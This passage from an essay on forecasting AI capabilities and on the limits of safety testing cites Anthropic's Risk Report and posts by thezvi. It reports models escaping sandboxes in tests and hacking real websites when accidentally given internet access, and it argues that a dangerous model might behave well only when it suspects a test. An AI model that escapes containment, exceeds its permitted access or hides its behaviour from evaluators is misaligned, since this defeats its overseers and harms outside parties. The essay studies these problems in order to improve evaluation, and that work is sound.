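That is possible, because the 43 percent comes from different tests, and a weakened sandbox may look more artificial. But a model could instead escape more often in tests than in real use if it treats the test as a puzzle and escaping as the intended solution, especially when the task is otherwise impossible.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how serious the problem is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means roughly that a model's thinking leads it towards actions that a reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. The argument relies partly on earlier Anthropic models not having had such misalignment. But the company lists two limitations of this evidence: a model's tendencies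 might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

thezvi thinks that awareness undermines the tests more than Anthropic accepts, particularly if a model really is dangerous. This is a strong point. A well-behaved model has little reason to act differently when it suspects a test, but a dangerous one might have a good reason to hide what it would do. Good test results are therefore least reliable for the models that developers most need to catch.

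Records of real use are less likely to have this problem, but someone has to examine them. thezvi notes that Anthropic accidentally gave models access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation. In three incidents, models hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after problems at OpenAI.

### Do smooth trends suffice?

The case for forecasting from smooth trends has strengthened since 2022. Loss is predictable over a wide range of compute, and models trained on the same data usually have similar abilities when they reach the same loss. Researchers have often made irregular results more predictable by choosing better metrics, training small models more carefully, or giving them help. If this continues, most apparent jumps may prove to be measurement failures, and a developer could forecast its next model from a well-designed series of small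 ones.

This case is convincing for average scores on established tests when the large and small models share a training recipe, but weaker for a new generation with a different recipe. Reasoning training raised mathematical ability faster than estimates from earlier models suggested, and AISI's trend for cyber tasks became outdated twice within six months. Even a perfect forecast of the average can miss a particular ability, as the results for Model 2 suggest.

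Most of the successful forecasts are also retrospective. The researchers fitted their formulas without the large models' scores, but they knew or could have looked up those scores while choosing their methods, so Hitchcock and Sober's warning about overfitting applies. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are better evidence in this respect, because the company recorded them before it could have known the results.

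Nobody appears to have shown that smooth trends in behaviour continue from one model generation to the next. The sandbox results fell fairly steadily over three Mythos models, but three points are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic's training choices probably caused the decline. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a later post by the blogger thezvi, raises a similar worry about dangerous biological skills. Each new model does a little better on the tests, and thezvi doubts that such tests will give advance warning of a sudden change.

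### Forecasts that can still be useful

A forecaster can give a range of model sizes at which an ability might appear, with probabilities, rather than a single size. Snell's team did this for APPS, with a most likely size of 325 billion parameters and a wide range around it. Someone planning a model with 300 billion parameters could conclude that it might succeed on APPS but that they shouldn't count on it. The forecast should also allow for chance in training, since one run can succeed while another that differs only in its random seed fails.

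One result can't show whether a probability was reasonable. If a forecaster gives many abilities a 70 percent chance of appearing in the next model, about seven in ten should appear. To check this, developers would have to record their forecasts before training begins, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Dated probabilities would also have settled the disagreement over how long AISI expected its Zero Energy network to resist attack.

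Forecasts can also use graded scores instead of pass or fail. A developer could forecast how many steps of a long task the next model will complete, or how much of a worked solution it will need to solve half the problems on a hard mathematics test. Someone could check the second forecast even if the model solved nothing without help. Converting a graded score into a probability of complete success would add uncertainty.

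Developers can also test a model during training. If they test it each time its training compute doubles, they will discover a new ability by the time compute reaches twice the level at which it appeared. Fine-tuning each checkpoint on a dangerous task, as Snell's team did with harmless ones, might give an earlier warning. The warning may come only weeks before training ends, but that could be enough to improve security or delay a release.

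A checkpoint from pretraining won't show how the finished model behaves, so developers need to repeat the tests after each stage of post-training. They also need to test a version close to the one people will use. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the released one. That test was therefore more likely to overstate the released model's AI research skills than understate them, but an early version could just as easily be weaker or better behaved than the final model.

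Developers can use the method for rare behaviour to monitor a model after release. Jones's team suggests tracking the highest probability of a harmful response to any request so far and updating the forecast as more requests arrive. The forecast can then reflect what users ask, including new kinds of attack, and developers can see whether the risk is growing faster than expected.
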